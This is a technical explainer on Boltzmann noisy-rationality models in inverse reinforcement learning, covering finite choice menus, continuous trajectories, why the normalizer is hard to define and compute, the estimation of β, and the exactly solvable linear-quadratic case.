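# Boltzmann models of human behavior in continuous action and trajectory spaces

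## The Boltzmann model of a person who demonstrates a task

Researchers in robotics and machine learning use the Boltzmann model to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The model assumes that people choose noisily, usually doing what serves their aims well, sometimes doing something a little worse, and rarely doing something much worse. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same exponential formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

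A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start to the end of a task. For a robot arm, the states could be joint positions and the actions joint velocities. A reward function with unknown parameters θ gives every trajectory a score, and a cost is a negative reward. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces and a learning system uses as evidence about the reward function. Inferring the reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control.

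*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) uses a drive across a city to illustrate why it is useful to infer an expert's preferences. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. Specifying such preferences by hand is hard even for small tasks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of inserting a peg into a hole from camera images.

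Demonstrations alone don't determine a person's reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, so it fits any behavior. People also demonstrate imperfectly. Hoegerman and Losey (2023) observe in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* that someone guiding a robot arm to carry a glass of water may lack the time or ability to arrange every joint. If a method requires perfect demonstrations, one small error can rule out every reward function except the trivial ones. The Boltzmann model avoids this by giving every trajectory some probability.

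### A finite menu

Suppose a person carries a full cup across a kitchen and can take one of three routes. Route A has reward 0, route B has reward −1 because it passes close to a chair, and route C has reward −2 because it passes close to two. Under the Boltzmann model the probability of option $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole menu. The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly higher reward is favored. With β = 1 the three exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. They add up to 1.503, and dividing each by that total gives the middle column below.

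| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (reward 0) | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.950 |
| Route B (reward −1) | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| Route C (reward −2) | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Average reward | −1.00 | −0.42 | −0.05 |

At β = 0 the person picks a route at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of taking the best route approaches 1. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Rewards of 10, 9 and 8 would give the same table, because the extra factor of exp(10β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

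Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice from the set of all trajectories the person could have demonstrated. The set is implicit because nobody gives the person a list of options. They acknowledge that nobody observes this set, so the system's designer may get it wrong, and the inferred reward may then be wrong too.

### Where the rule came from

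The formula predates robot learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. In the kitchen, route A is 2.7 times as likely as route B at β = 1, and blocking route C does not change that ratio. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's main result that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a positive number $v_i$ and the person chooses it with probability $v_i/\sum_j v_j$. The axiom does not specify how $v_i$ relates to reward. Adding the assumption that $v_i=\exp(\beta R_i)$ gives the Boltzmann formula.

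Luce's rule can also be derived by assuming that the person evaluates each option with some random error and then takes whichever looks best. The choices obey the rule if the errors are independent and follow the double exponential distribution (a skewed bell curve with a long right tail). Yellott proved that no other error distribution does this once people choose among three options as well as two. A larger β means smaller errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β in units of reward. These are errors in the person's evaluation of the options, not variability in the muscles that carry out the choice.

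An appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a more recent justification, which makes no claim about mental errors. It considers a person who settles for an average reward ε below the best possible. Many distributions over the options have that average. The one with the highest entropy, which adds the least structure beyond that average, is the Boltzmann distribution, and its β falls as ε rises. In the bottom row of the table, a shortfall of 0.42 corresponds to β = 1 and 0.05 to β = 3.

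*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to alternatives to the Boltzmann rule that put other random errors on the utilities. Marketing researchers use these models widely, and they are about as plausible on their face. The Boltzmann form is easy to write down and differentiate, which probably explains much of its popularity.

Ziebart and colleagues brought the rule to whole trajectories in 2008. They had GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 counts such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Collect these counts in a vector $f(\tau)$ for a route τ. The authors looked for the maximum entropy distribution over routes whose average counts match those of the drivers, and the answer is

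$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

which is the menu formula with routes as the options, a reward that is linear in the counts, and β absorbed into θ. The denominator $Z(\theta)$, the sum of the exponentials over all routes, is the normalizer, also called the partition function.

The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming rather than adding them up one by one. The algorithm assigns the value 1 to the possible end points and works backward. The value of a road segment is the exponential of its reward times the sum of the values of the segments a driver can reach next. The value at the starting point is then the sum over all routes from there. Ratios of neighboring values give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass with those probabilities gives the expected number of visits to every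 segment. On withheld trips, the most likely route under the fitted model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. For speed, the researchers compared each trip only with a smaller class of reasonably good routes, so they had to decide which alternatives to include even though the road map was finite.

### From a sum to an integral

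A hand that moves through space has no list of routes. Between any two paths there is another, and dynamic programming over a finite set of states no longer applies directly. The usual step is to keep the formula and replace the sum with an integral:

$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\int \exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau'))\,d\tau'$$

The left side is now a probability density. Any single trajectory has probability zero, and the probability of a region of trajectories is the integral of the density over that region. A density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units of measurement.

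In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) object that Luce's rule describes choices among distinct options, whereas trajectories form a continuum in which every option has near-copies. The symbol $d\tau'$ also implies a choice about which sets of trajectories count as equally large. For most tasks, nobody can compute the integral exactly.

The formula also assumes that the person's actions fully determine the trajectory. When chance also affects the state, weighting whole trajectories by their reward implies that the person seeks out risky actions, as Gleave and Toyer show. The maximum causal entropy policy corrects this with a step-by-step form of the model, in which each action depends only on what has happened so far. The two forms agree when the dynamics are deterministic.

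### The formula as a likelihood

So far the reward has been known and the behavior uncertain. Inverse reinforcement learning turns this around: the demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are known, and the density, read as a function of θ, measures how well each candidate reward function accounts for them. For independent demonstrations the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta R_\theta(\tau_i)-N\log Z(\theta)$$

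Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, $\prod_i p(\tau_i\mid\theta)$. Bayesian methods start from a prior $P(\theta)$ and apply Bayes' rule, $P(\theta\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)\propto P(\theta)\prod_i p(\tau_i\mid\theta)$, which gives a distribution over reward functions rather than a single estimate.

An example from Hoegerman and Losey shows what the normalizer does. A person teaches a robot the angle $s$ at which to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). Two reward functions are equally likely beforehand: $-5(s+1)$, which favors horizontal, and $-(\pi/2-s)$, which favors vertical. The person holds the cup at exactly $s=0$, the best angle under the horizontal reward and the worst under the vertical one. Yet the rewards at that angle are −5 and −1.57, so comparing only their exponentials, with β = 1, gives the vertical reward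 a probability of 97%. The horizontal reward is low at every angle, so its normalizer is also small, about 0.0013 against 0.79. Dividing by the normalizers raises the probability of the horizontal reward to 95%, because the demonstration is now judged against everything else the person could have done. The normalizer drops out of the comparison only if it is the same for every θ.

For a linear reward, $R_\theta(\tau)=\theta^\top f(\tau)$, the slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form. The first term of $\ell$ contributes β times the sum of the observed features. For the other term, differentiate under the integral sign:

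$$\nabla_\theta\log Z(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\int \beta f(\tau)\exp(\beta\theta^\top f(\tau))\,d\tau=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(\tau)]$$

The integral weights the features of each trajectory by its density under the current θ, so it is an average over the behavior that the model predicts. Putting the two parts together,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)=N\beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(\tau)]\right)$$

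The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average observed features minus the average features expected under the model. If drivers use more interstate than the current model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up, and fitting stops when the two averages agree. Because the reward is linear in the features, the fitted model's trajectories then have the same average reward as the demonstrations, whatever the demonstrators' true weights are. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

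The observed average can be computed directly from the data. The expected average is an integral over all trajectories divided by the normalizer, and it changes with every update of θ.

### A reach toward a target

One example is simple enough to solve completely. A person reaches for a target $g$ in $d$ dimensions, and the hand lands at $a$. Let the trajectory consist of that single action, with reward

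$$R(a)=-w\lVert a-g\rVert^2$$

where the weight $w$ says how quickly reward falls with distance from the target. The density is proportional to $\exp(-\beta w\lVert a-g\rVert^2)$, which is a Gaussian centered on the target. Matching it to the standard form $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$ gives a variance of $\sigma^2=1/(2\beta w)$ in each dimension, and the integral over all landing points is

$$Z=\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta w}\right)^{d/2}$$

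With $w$ = 1 per cm² and β = 2, the variance is 0.25 cm² and the standard deviation is 0.5 cm. On a flat table ($d$ = 2), $Z$ is 1.57 cm², and about 86% of reaches land within a centimeter of the target. The average shortfall in reward is $d/(2\beta)$, here 0.5. It doesn't depend on $w$, because a larger $w$ penalizes misses more but also shrinks the predicted scatter by just enough to compensate.

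If the target is unknown, a method can ignore the normalizer $Z$ and still correctly estimate the target as the average landing point, because $Z$ does not depend on the target's position. Estimating the weight $w$ requires $Z$. Without it, the log-likelihood is $-\beta w$ times the sum of squared distances, so the best value of $w$ is zero, which would mean the person doesn't care where the hand lands. With $Z$ included, the gradient is zero when the observed mean squared distance equals the expected one, $d/(2\beta w)$. If reaches on the table ($d = 2$) have a mean squared distance of 0.5 cm², the estimate is $\beta w$ = 2 per cm².

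The data can determine only the product of the weight and β. A weight of 1 with β = 2 produces the same Gaussian as a weight of 2 with β = 1, or a weight of 0.5 with β = 4, and observing more reaches will not distinguish them. A tight cluster of landing points may come from a person who minds small misses a lot, or from one who minds them mildly and optimizes very consistently. The same holds for any reward function that the analyst is free to rescale, because multiplying it by a constant and dividing β by that constant leaves every density unchanged. Relative weights are easier to estimate. In route choice, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of the field, the time and cost coefficients can support an estimate of what travelers' time is worth, but only once the analyst has fixed the scale, and only if the unmodeled influences on the choice are unrelated to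 time and cost.

Most current Bayesian methods leave the choice of β to the designer, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In the reaching task, a wrong choice does not harm prediction because $w$ compensates for it, but it does harm when something else fixes the scale of the reward, such as a prior over θ or a short list of candidates. In the cup example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the belief in horizontal from 95% to 61% on the same demonstration. The 2026 paper tested the effect in small grid worlds by training its method under four values of β for each of several demonstrators, who ranged from random to optimal. The choice of β explained more of the variation in the results as the number of demonstrations grew, so collecting more data does not reliably correct a wrong choice.

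A designer can also estimate β along with θ, provided that some convention, such as a fixed length for θ, sets the scale. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own β, on the grounds that people attend to some features and neglect others. It uses one set of β values for a person's initial demonstrations and another for those the person gives after being told which features to watch, but assumes the same reward function for both. These values still come from tuning on simulated human feedback.

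## Why the normalizer over continuous trajectories is hard to define and compute

The normalizer had a short formula in the reaching task, but it has none in most tasks. For some ordinary reward functions, the integral that defines it is infinite, so the Boltzmann distribution is undefined. When the integral is finite, the computation it requires grows rapidly with the number of joints and time steps, and it must be repeated for each new estimate of θ. The normalizer's value also depends on the choice of measure on the space of trajectories, which the usual formula does not specify.

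### When the integral is infinite

A probability density has to integrate to one, so the Boltzmann model needs a finite $Z$. With a finite set of options, $Z$ is always finite. In an unbounded space, it is infinite whenever the reward has a lower bound. Suppose no landing point has a reward below $-c$. Then $\exp(\beta R)$ is at least $\exp(-\beta c)$ everywhere, and the integral of any positive constant over an infinite area is infinite. The quadratic reward in the reaching task avoids this problem because it falls without limit as the hand lands farther from the target.

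Rewards with a lower bound are common, since many tasks only distinguish success from failure. Suppose the reward for a reach is 0 if the hand lands within 1 cm of the target and −5 if it lands anywhere else, with β = 1. Each square centimeter of failure has a weight of exp(−5), or about 0.0067, but an endless plane has infinitely many square centimeters, so the normalizer is infinite. The obvious fix is to limit where the hand can land.

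| Where the hand can land | Z (cm²) | Probability of hitting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Square of 30 cm | 9.2 | 34% |
| Square of 1 m | 70.5 | 4.5% |
| Square of 10 m | 6,741 | 0.05% |

The reward and β are the same in all three rows. The predicted hit rate falls only because the larger regions contain more points that miss the target. The boundary is therefore part of the model, and it has to match where the person's hand could actually have gone.

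An infinite integral can also arise when the reward is constant along some direction in action space. For example, if two commands $u_1$ and $u_2$ move a hand along a line by $u_1+u_2$, with reward $-(u_1+u_2-g)^2$, then moving a kilometer left and then a kilometer right earns the same reward as not moving. The reward is constant along every line on which $u_1+u_2$ is fixed, so the integral diverges. Subtracting a small penalty $\lambda(u_1^2+u_2^2)$ makes the reward fall in every direction. For $g=0$ the normalizer is then $\pi/(\beta\sqrt{\lambda(\lambda+2)})$, which is finite for any positive $\lambda$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

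*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) includes such a term in its model of a person who pushes on a moving robot arm to correct it. The cost of a push is the cost of the resulting trajectory plus λ times the squared torque. The term is there because people avoid needless effort, but it also keeps the integral over all possible pushes finite, provided the trajectory cost is bounded below.

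Theoretical work usually assumes that the normalizer is finite. For example, a convergence result in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) requires bounded action values and a finite integral of their exponentials over all actions. When the values are bounded, that integral is finite exactly when the set of actions has finite volume, so the two assumptions together rule out a motor whose torque has no upper limit.

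### Too many trajectories to add up

If the integral is finite, the crudest way to compute it is to replace the continuum with a grid and add up the exponentials. This works well for one reach on a table, because a 1 mm grid over one square meter has a million points, which a laptop can sum over in a moment.

If a robot arm has seven joints and moves for 50 time steps, and each joint command can take only 10 values, a trajectory is a sequence of 350 choices. There are $10^{350}$ such trajectories, too many for any computer to list.

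Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing routes by working backward through the road map, and the same method, dynamic programming, applies here in principle. It needs only one value for each state, however many trajectories pass through it. The arm's state consists of seven joint positions and seven joint velocities. With 10 values for each of these 14 numbers, the grid has $10^{14}$ cells and takes up 800 terabytes at eight bytes per value. For each cell and time step, the algorithm has to sum over $10^7$ possible joint commands. Over 50 steps this comes to $5\times10^{22}$ terms, which would take about 1,600 years at a trillion terms per second.

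The grid in this estimate is also far too coarse for a task like carrying a cup of water. For a joint that turns a full circle, 10 values are 36 degrees apart. Doubling the resolution of every position and velocity multiplies the number of cells by $2^{14}$, or 16,384.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, explain that computing $Z$ requires the complete policy for the current reward, and that the computation needed to find this policy grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, consider exact dynamic programming practical only in small, discrete domains. They add that it is impossible when the dynamics are unknown, because the backward pass requires knowing which state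 follows from each action.

The sum is so large because the state has many dimensions, not simply because it is continuous. A single joint's state is two numbers, and a 1,000 by 1,000 grid covers it finely with a million cells. Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments were easy to handle for a similar reason, since a driver's state is one entry in a list. A person's arm, however, has about as many dimensions as the robot's.

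### A new integral for every reward function

In the reaching task, dropping $Z$ drove the estimate of the weight $w$ to zero. Finn and colleagues write the learner's loss as the average cost of the demonstrations plus $\log Z$, which shows why this happens in general. A learner can always reduce the first term by lowering the cost of every trajectory. But the second term rises when the cost of any trajectory falls, whether or not it was demonstrated, so the loss falls only if the demonstrations' cost drops relative to that of the alternatives. Without $\log Z$, training a neural network with unrestricted outputs would push all costs toward minus infinity.

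Estimating only the target's position did not require $Z$ in the earlier example, but it does near a boundary. Suppose the standard deviation is still 0.5 cm and the hand cannot leave the table. The hand lands 0.5 cm from the edge, midway between one candidate target at the edge and another 1 cm inside it. Both targets are 0.5 cm away, so their exponentials are equal. But the edge cuts off half of the Gaussian around the first target and only 2% of the Gaussian around the second. The first target therefore has about half the normalizer, which makes it almost twice as probable. Joint limits, walls and torque limits have the same effect in larger problems.

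The normalizer also determines how precisely the demonstrations pin down θ. Its first derivative gives the expected features, and differentiating once more gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta\log Z(\theta)=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta[f(\tau)]$$

where the right side is the covariance of the features over the behavior that the model predicts. A feature that varies a lot under the model makes the likelihood sharply curved, and its weight is easy to estimate. A feature that hardly varies leaves its weight uncertain. In the reaching task the standard error of $w$ after $N$ reaches is $w\sqrt{2/(Nd)}$ when β is known, so 50 reaches on a table give the weight to within about 14%.

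In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for rewards linear in the features, the squared error in θ, weighted by the curvature of the learner's objective, falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. The result holds in continuous spaces, even when no reward in the class can reproduce the person's behavior, in which case the estimate approaches the best available fit. The number of demonstrations is therefore a smaller problem than the integral, since a learner that updates θ 1,000 times needs $Z$, or at least its gradient, 1,000 times.

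Some methods omit $Z$ anyway, with consequences that researchers have measured, and others replace it with something easier to compute. For the step that updates θ, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues replace the integral over all trajectories with the exponential term for a single trajectory, the one the robot was following before the person pushed it. The log-likelihood then depends on the difference in features between the corrected trajectory and the original. Unlike a constant, this approximation depends on θ, but it makes the log-likelihood linear in θ, so fitting the data alone would drive the weights to infinity. They therefore add a Gaussian prior around the current weights, and if the robot fully trusts every push, the width of that prior sets the size of each update.

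### What counts as an equal volume of trajectories

A person moves a hand by 1 meter at an average speed between 0.5 and 2 m/s. All speeds have the same reward. How likely is the person to move faster than 1 m/s?

Since every reach earns the same reward, the Boltzmann density should be uniform. If it is uniform over speeds, the probability that the person moves faster than 1 m/s is 2/3, because 1 to 2 m/s is two thirds of the range from 0.5 to 2 m/s. But the same reaches last between 0.5 and 2 seconds, and those faster than 1 m/s take less than 1 second. If the density is uniform over durations, the probability is therefore 1/3.

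Neither calculation contains an error. A density is probability per unit of something, and a second's worth of durations does not correspond to a fixed range of speeds. The change-of-variables rule converts one density into the other. If $v=1/T$ is the speed for a duration $T$, then

$$p_v(v)=p_T(1/v)\left|\frac{dT}{dv}\right|=\frac{p_T(1/v)}{v^2}$$

A uniform density of 2/3 per second over durations becomes $2/(3v^2)$ over speeds, which favors slow reaches. If $p_v$ follows this rule, both descriptions give 1/3. They contradict each other only when someone writes $\exp(\beta R)$ in each set of coordinates and omits the extra factor. This problem arises with nonlinear changes of coordinates. Switching from centimeters to inches doesn't cause it, because that multiplies every density by the same constant.

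Philosophers of probability have long known about this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. The probability that a side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether we assume that length, face area or volume is uniformly distributed. E. T. Jaynes replied that equivalent versions of a problem should get the same probabilities. In the reaching example, a density that is uniform over the logarithm of speed is also uniform over the logarithm of duration, and both versions give 1/2. But not every problem has a unique answer of this kind. Jaynes's *Prior Probabilities* (1968) presents the principle of maximum entropy as only one step toward removing the arbitrariness. The principle is not enough by itself, because the entropy of a continuous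 distribution also changes with the coordinates.

The general form of the model makes the missing choice visible:

$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\int p_0(\tau)\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))\,d\tau$$

Here $p_0$ is the reference measure, which defines what counts as an equal volume of trajectories before reward is considered. When the coordinates change, $p_0$ changes by the rule above, so the probabilities stay the same. The formula without $p_0$ is the special case in which $p_0$ is constant in whatever coordinates the analyst uses.

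The puzzle about cubes is about what to believe in a state of ignorance. In a model of behavior, $p_0$ has a more concrete meaning, because it is the distribution of what the person does at β = 0, when reward has no influence. Which $p_0$ is correct is therefore a factual question, though one that is hard to test.

#### What the wrong measure does to an inferred reward

Since $p_0\exp(\beta R)$ equals $\exp(\beta R+\log p_0)$, changing the reference measure has the same effect as adding $\frac{1}{\beta}\log p_0$ to the reward. Suppose a person is indifferent to speed and the durations of their reaches are uniformly distributed, giving an average speed of 0.92 m/s. An analyst who assumes that indifferent people spread evenly over speeds expects an average of 1.25 m/s. To match the observed average with a reward of θ$v$ and β = 1, the analyst needs θ to be about −2 per m/s. The person then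 appears to dislike speed, and recording more reaches makes the analyst more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

A larger β shrinks the error, because the spurious term is divided by β. But each time step can add to $\log p_0$, so its total over a long trajectory may not be small.

For trajectories of a robot or an arm, integrating over $d\tau$ also requires choosing a measure. The 50-step movement of the seven-joint arm consists of 700 numbers for the states and 350 for the actions. If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the actions determine the rest of the trajectory. The trajectories from a given start that obey the dynamics therefore form a 350-dimensional surface in a 1,050-dimensional space. This surface has zero ordinary volume, so the integral needs a different measure. Levine and Koltun integrate over action sequences, counting each one equally. Finn and colleagues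 describe $Z$ as an integral over all trajectories consistent with the dynamics, and Gammelli and colleagues write an integral over $d\tau$ without specifying the measure.

A uniform distribution over joint angles is not uniform over hand positions, even for a simple arm with two links of equal length, a shoulder that turns freely and an elbow that bends from straight to fully folded. If all joint angles are equally likely, the hand is in the outermost tenth of its reach 29% of the time, compared with 19% if all hand positions are equally likely. Near full extension, changing the elbow angle hardly moves the hand, so a wide range of elbow angles puts the hand in a thin ring.

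#### How recent work states the measure

Recent theoretical papers are more explicit about the reference measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define both the entropy and the Boltzmann density relative to a finite measure on the set of actions, such as counting measure for a finite set or ordinary volume for a bounded one. They also assume bounded rewards, which ensures that the normalizer is finite. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the set of actions has measure $M$, the normalizer for a single choice lies between $M\exp(\beta r_{\min})$ and $M\exp(\beta r_{\max})$.

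*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers rewards by first estimating how likely a person is to take each action. The main text assumes a finite list of actions. An appendix extends the method to continuous actions, still using a finite reference measure, and starts from the logarithm of the observed density with respect to that measure. It then proves that only one bounded reward is consistent with the behavior once the analyst has fixed the average reward in each state.

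The uniqueness holds for a given measure. In a task with a single decision, the recovered reward is the log-density with respect to that measure, plus a constant. For the person with uniform durations, measuring by duration gives a flat reward, while measuring by speed gives $-2\log v$ plus a constant. Under the second reward, halving the speed is worth about 1.4 units to the person. Stating the measure makes this dependence explicit, but the theorem does not determine which measure is right.

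If the reference measure is a probability distribution, it adds up to one, so $Z$ is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses such a measure for language models, weighting each exponential in the sum over possible responses by the probability of that response under a reference policy. The same argument works for trajectories. In the task with rewards of 0 and −5, if $p_0$ is a Gaussian around the target with a standard deviation of 10 cm, $Z$ is finite even without a table edge, and the probability of a hit is 43%. With a standard deviation of 20 cm it is 16%. The result now depends on the width of $p_0$ instead of the position of the boundary, and the choice of width needs just as much justification.

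This also makes the reward hard to distinguish from the measure. A constant $p_0$ with an action cost $\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2$ produces the same density as a Gaussian $p_0$ with no action cost. We therefore cannot tell from data gathered at one value of β whether a person avoids large commands or just rarely produces them. The two models' predictions would differ if β rose because the stakes were higher, since β multiplies the cost but not the Gaussian. Another candidate for $p_0$ is the distribution of movements that random noise would produce in an uncontrolled body.

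Bobu and colleagues show in *LESS is More* how near-copies of an option skew a Boltzmann model's predictions. If a left route and a right route are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 0.5, but adding two near-copies of the right route lowers the left route's probability to 0.25. In their online experiment, 41% of participants who faced such a set of routes went left, while the Boltzmann model predicted 23%.

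Their alternative divides the weight of each trajectory by the density of trajectories with similar features, which gave a prediction of 47.5%. This amounts to choosing a $p_0$ that gives each trajectory less weight in crowded regions. The experiment shows that counting every trajectory equally can give a poor prediction. It provides little evidence about which measure suits arm movements, because people chose among a handful of paths drawn on a grid and only 37 of them saw the enlarged set of paths.

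### Expected loss grows with the number of dimensions

In the reaching task the average shortfall in reward was $d/(2\beta)$, whatever the weight $w$. The same is true for any quadratic reward with a single peak, however differently it curves in different directions. Let the best trajectory be $\tau^*$ and let the reward be

$$R(\tau)=R^*-\tfrac12(\tau-\tau^*)^\top A\,(\tau-\tau^*)$$

where $A$ is a positive definite matrix that describes how sharply reward falls. With a constant $p_0$, the Boltzmann density is a Gaussian centered on $\tau^*$ with covariance $(\beta A)^{-1}$. The expected loss is

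$$\mathbb{E}[R^*-R(\tau)]=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(A\,(\beta A)^{-1}\right)=\frac{d}{2\beta}$$

The matrix $A$ cancels for the same reason that $w$ did, and every direction contributes $1/(2\beta)$. Physicists call this result the equipartition theorem, by which each quadratic term in a system's energy has the same average value at a given temperature.

With 100 action dimensions and β = 1, the expected loss is 50 units of reward, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of losing less than 25 units is under 1 in 100,000. The model therefore predicts that the person will practically never come close to the best trajectory's reward, even though that trajectory has the highest density. This happens because, in 100 dimensions, there is far more volume a moderate distance from the peak than near it.

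The number of dimensions $d$ depends partly on the time step the analyst chooses. A one-second movement has 50 commands per joint at a time step of 20 milliseconds and 100 at 10 milliseconds. Halving the step doubles $d$, which doubles the expected loss from 50 to 100 even though the task and β have not changed.

The extra loss comes from the commands, which jitter more as the time step shrinks, while the predicted path of the hand barely changes. Suppose each command $u$ is an acceleration that lasts for a time $\Delta t$ and adds $c\,u^2\Delta t$ to the loss. The model gives each command a variance of $1/(2\beta c\,\Delta t)$, which doubles when the step is halved. But each command changes the velocity by only $u\,\Delta t$, so over a movement of duration $T$ the total change in velocity has variance $T/(2\beta c)$, which does not depend on $\Delta t$.

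#### Comparing β across tasks

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use the result in reverse to estimate β from a single push on a robot arm. They compare the effort of the push with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. Their estimate, after a Gaussian approximation of the integral, is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

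where $u$ is the observed push, $u^*$ is the most efficient one and $k$ is the number of action dimensions. This is the value of β at which the expected loss equals the observed loss.

They interpret a low estimate as a sign that the person was trying to correct something the robot has no feature for. Twelve people each pushed a seven-joint arm carrying a cup, in order to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The estimates were significantly higher when the person was correcting something the robot had a feature for, and close to zero otherwise. All these estimates come from the same arm, so $k$ is constant and doesn't distort comparisons between them. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extends the approach to full demonstrations.

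The number of dimensions $d$ affects comparisons of β between tasks. Someone who loses 5 units of reward on average has β = 0.2 in a reach with two dimensions and β = 35 in a movement with 350, which makes the same person look 175 times as rational in the longer movement. Using β = 0.2 for the longer movement would predict an average loss of 875 units. The estimate of β also depends on how often a movement is sampled. Real hand movements are smooth on the scale of a few milliseconds, so sampling the same movement twice as often doubles $d$ but leaves the measured loss about the same, and the estimate of β doubles as a result.

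Designers sometimes measure β in a separate calibration phase, in which a person pursues a reward function that the system already knows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a known reward as necessary because β is otherwise not identifiable. But a known reward fixes only the units of β. The estimator in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) contains the logarithm of a sum over the set of everything the person could have done, so the estimate of β still depends on what the designer includes in that set.

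In the kitchen example, a person whose average reward is −0.42 has β = 1 if the only options are routes A, B and C. With ten more routes as bad as C, the same average implies β = 1.96, because doing equally well among more bad options takes more consistency. A designer who reuses a calibrated β must therefore keep the set of alternatives, the time step and the reference measure the same, or convert β so that the expected loss stays realistic in the new task.

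## The exactly solvable case: linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Dynamic programming failed for the seven-joint arm because a grid needs a separate value for every cell. In some tasks, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and every cost is quadratic, meaning it grows with the square of a command or of the distance from a goal. The value function then has a known shape, so a few matrices can replace the grid and the integral over trajectories has an exact answer. Engineers call the problem of minimizing the total cost in these tasks the linear-quadratic regulator.

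*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) showed that almost the same calculation gives a probability distribution over what an imperfect person will do.

### Soft values

Causal entropy is the total uncertainty in a person's actions, where the uncertainty in each action takes into account everything that has happened so far but nothing that comes later. Many policies reproduce the average features of a set of demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the one with the highest causal entropy follows from a backward recursion. Written with an explicit β, it is

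$$Q_t(x,u)=r_t(x,u)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\mid x,u\right]$$

$$V_t(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\int\exp(\beta Q_t(x,u))\,du,\qquad \pi_t(u\mid x)=\exp\big(\beta(Q_t(x,u)-V_t(x))\big)$$

The recursion starts from the reward for the final state. $Q_t$ is the value of taking action $u$ in state $x$, and $V_t$ is the value of being in state $x$. These values are called soft because $V_t$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q_t$ over all actions, rather than the exact maximum used in ordinary optimal control. The policy $\pi_t$ is a Boltzmann distribution over single actions that uses each action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

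If the dynamics are deterministic, these step-by-step probabilities multiply to give the Boltzmann model of whole trajectories. The expectation disappears, so each factor contributes its reward plus the next state's value minus the current state's value. All the intermediate values cancel in the product, leaving $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$ divided by $\exp(\beta V_0(x_0))$. The normalizer for trajectories that start at $x_0$ is therefore

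$$Z=\exp(\beta V_0(x_0))$$

and the recursion computes the integral over all trajectories one action at a time.

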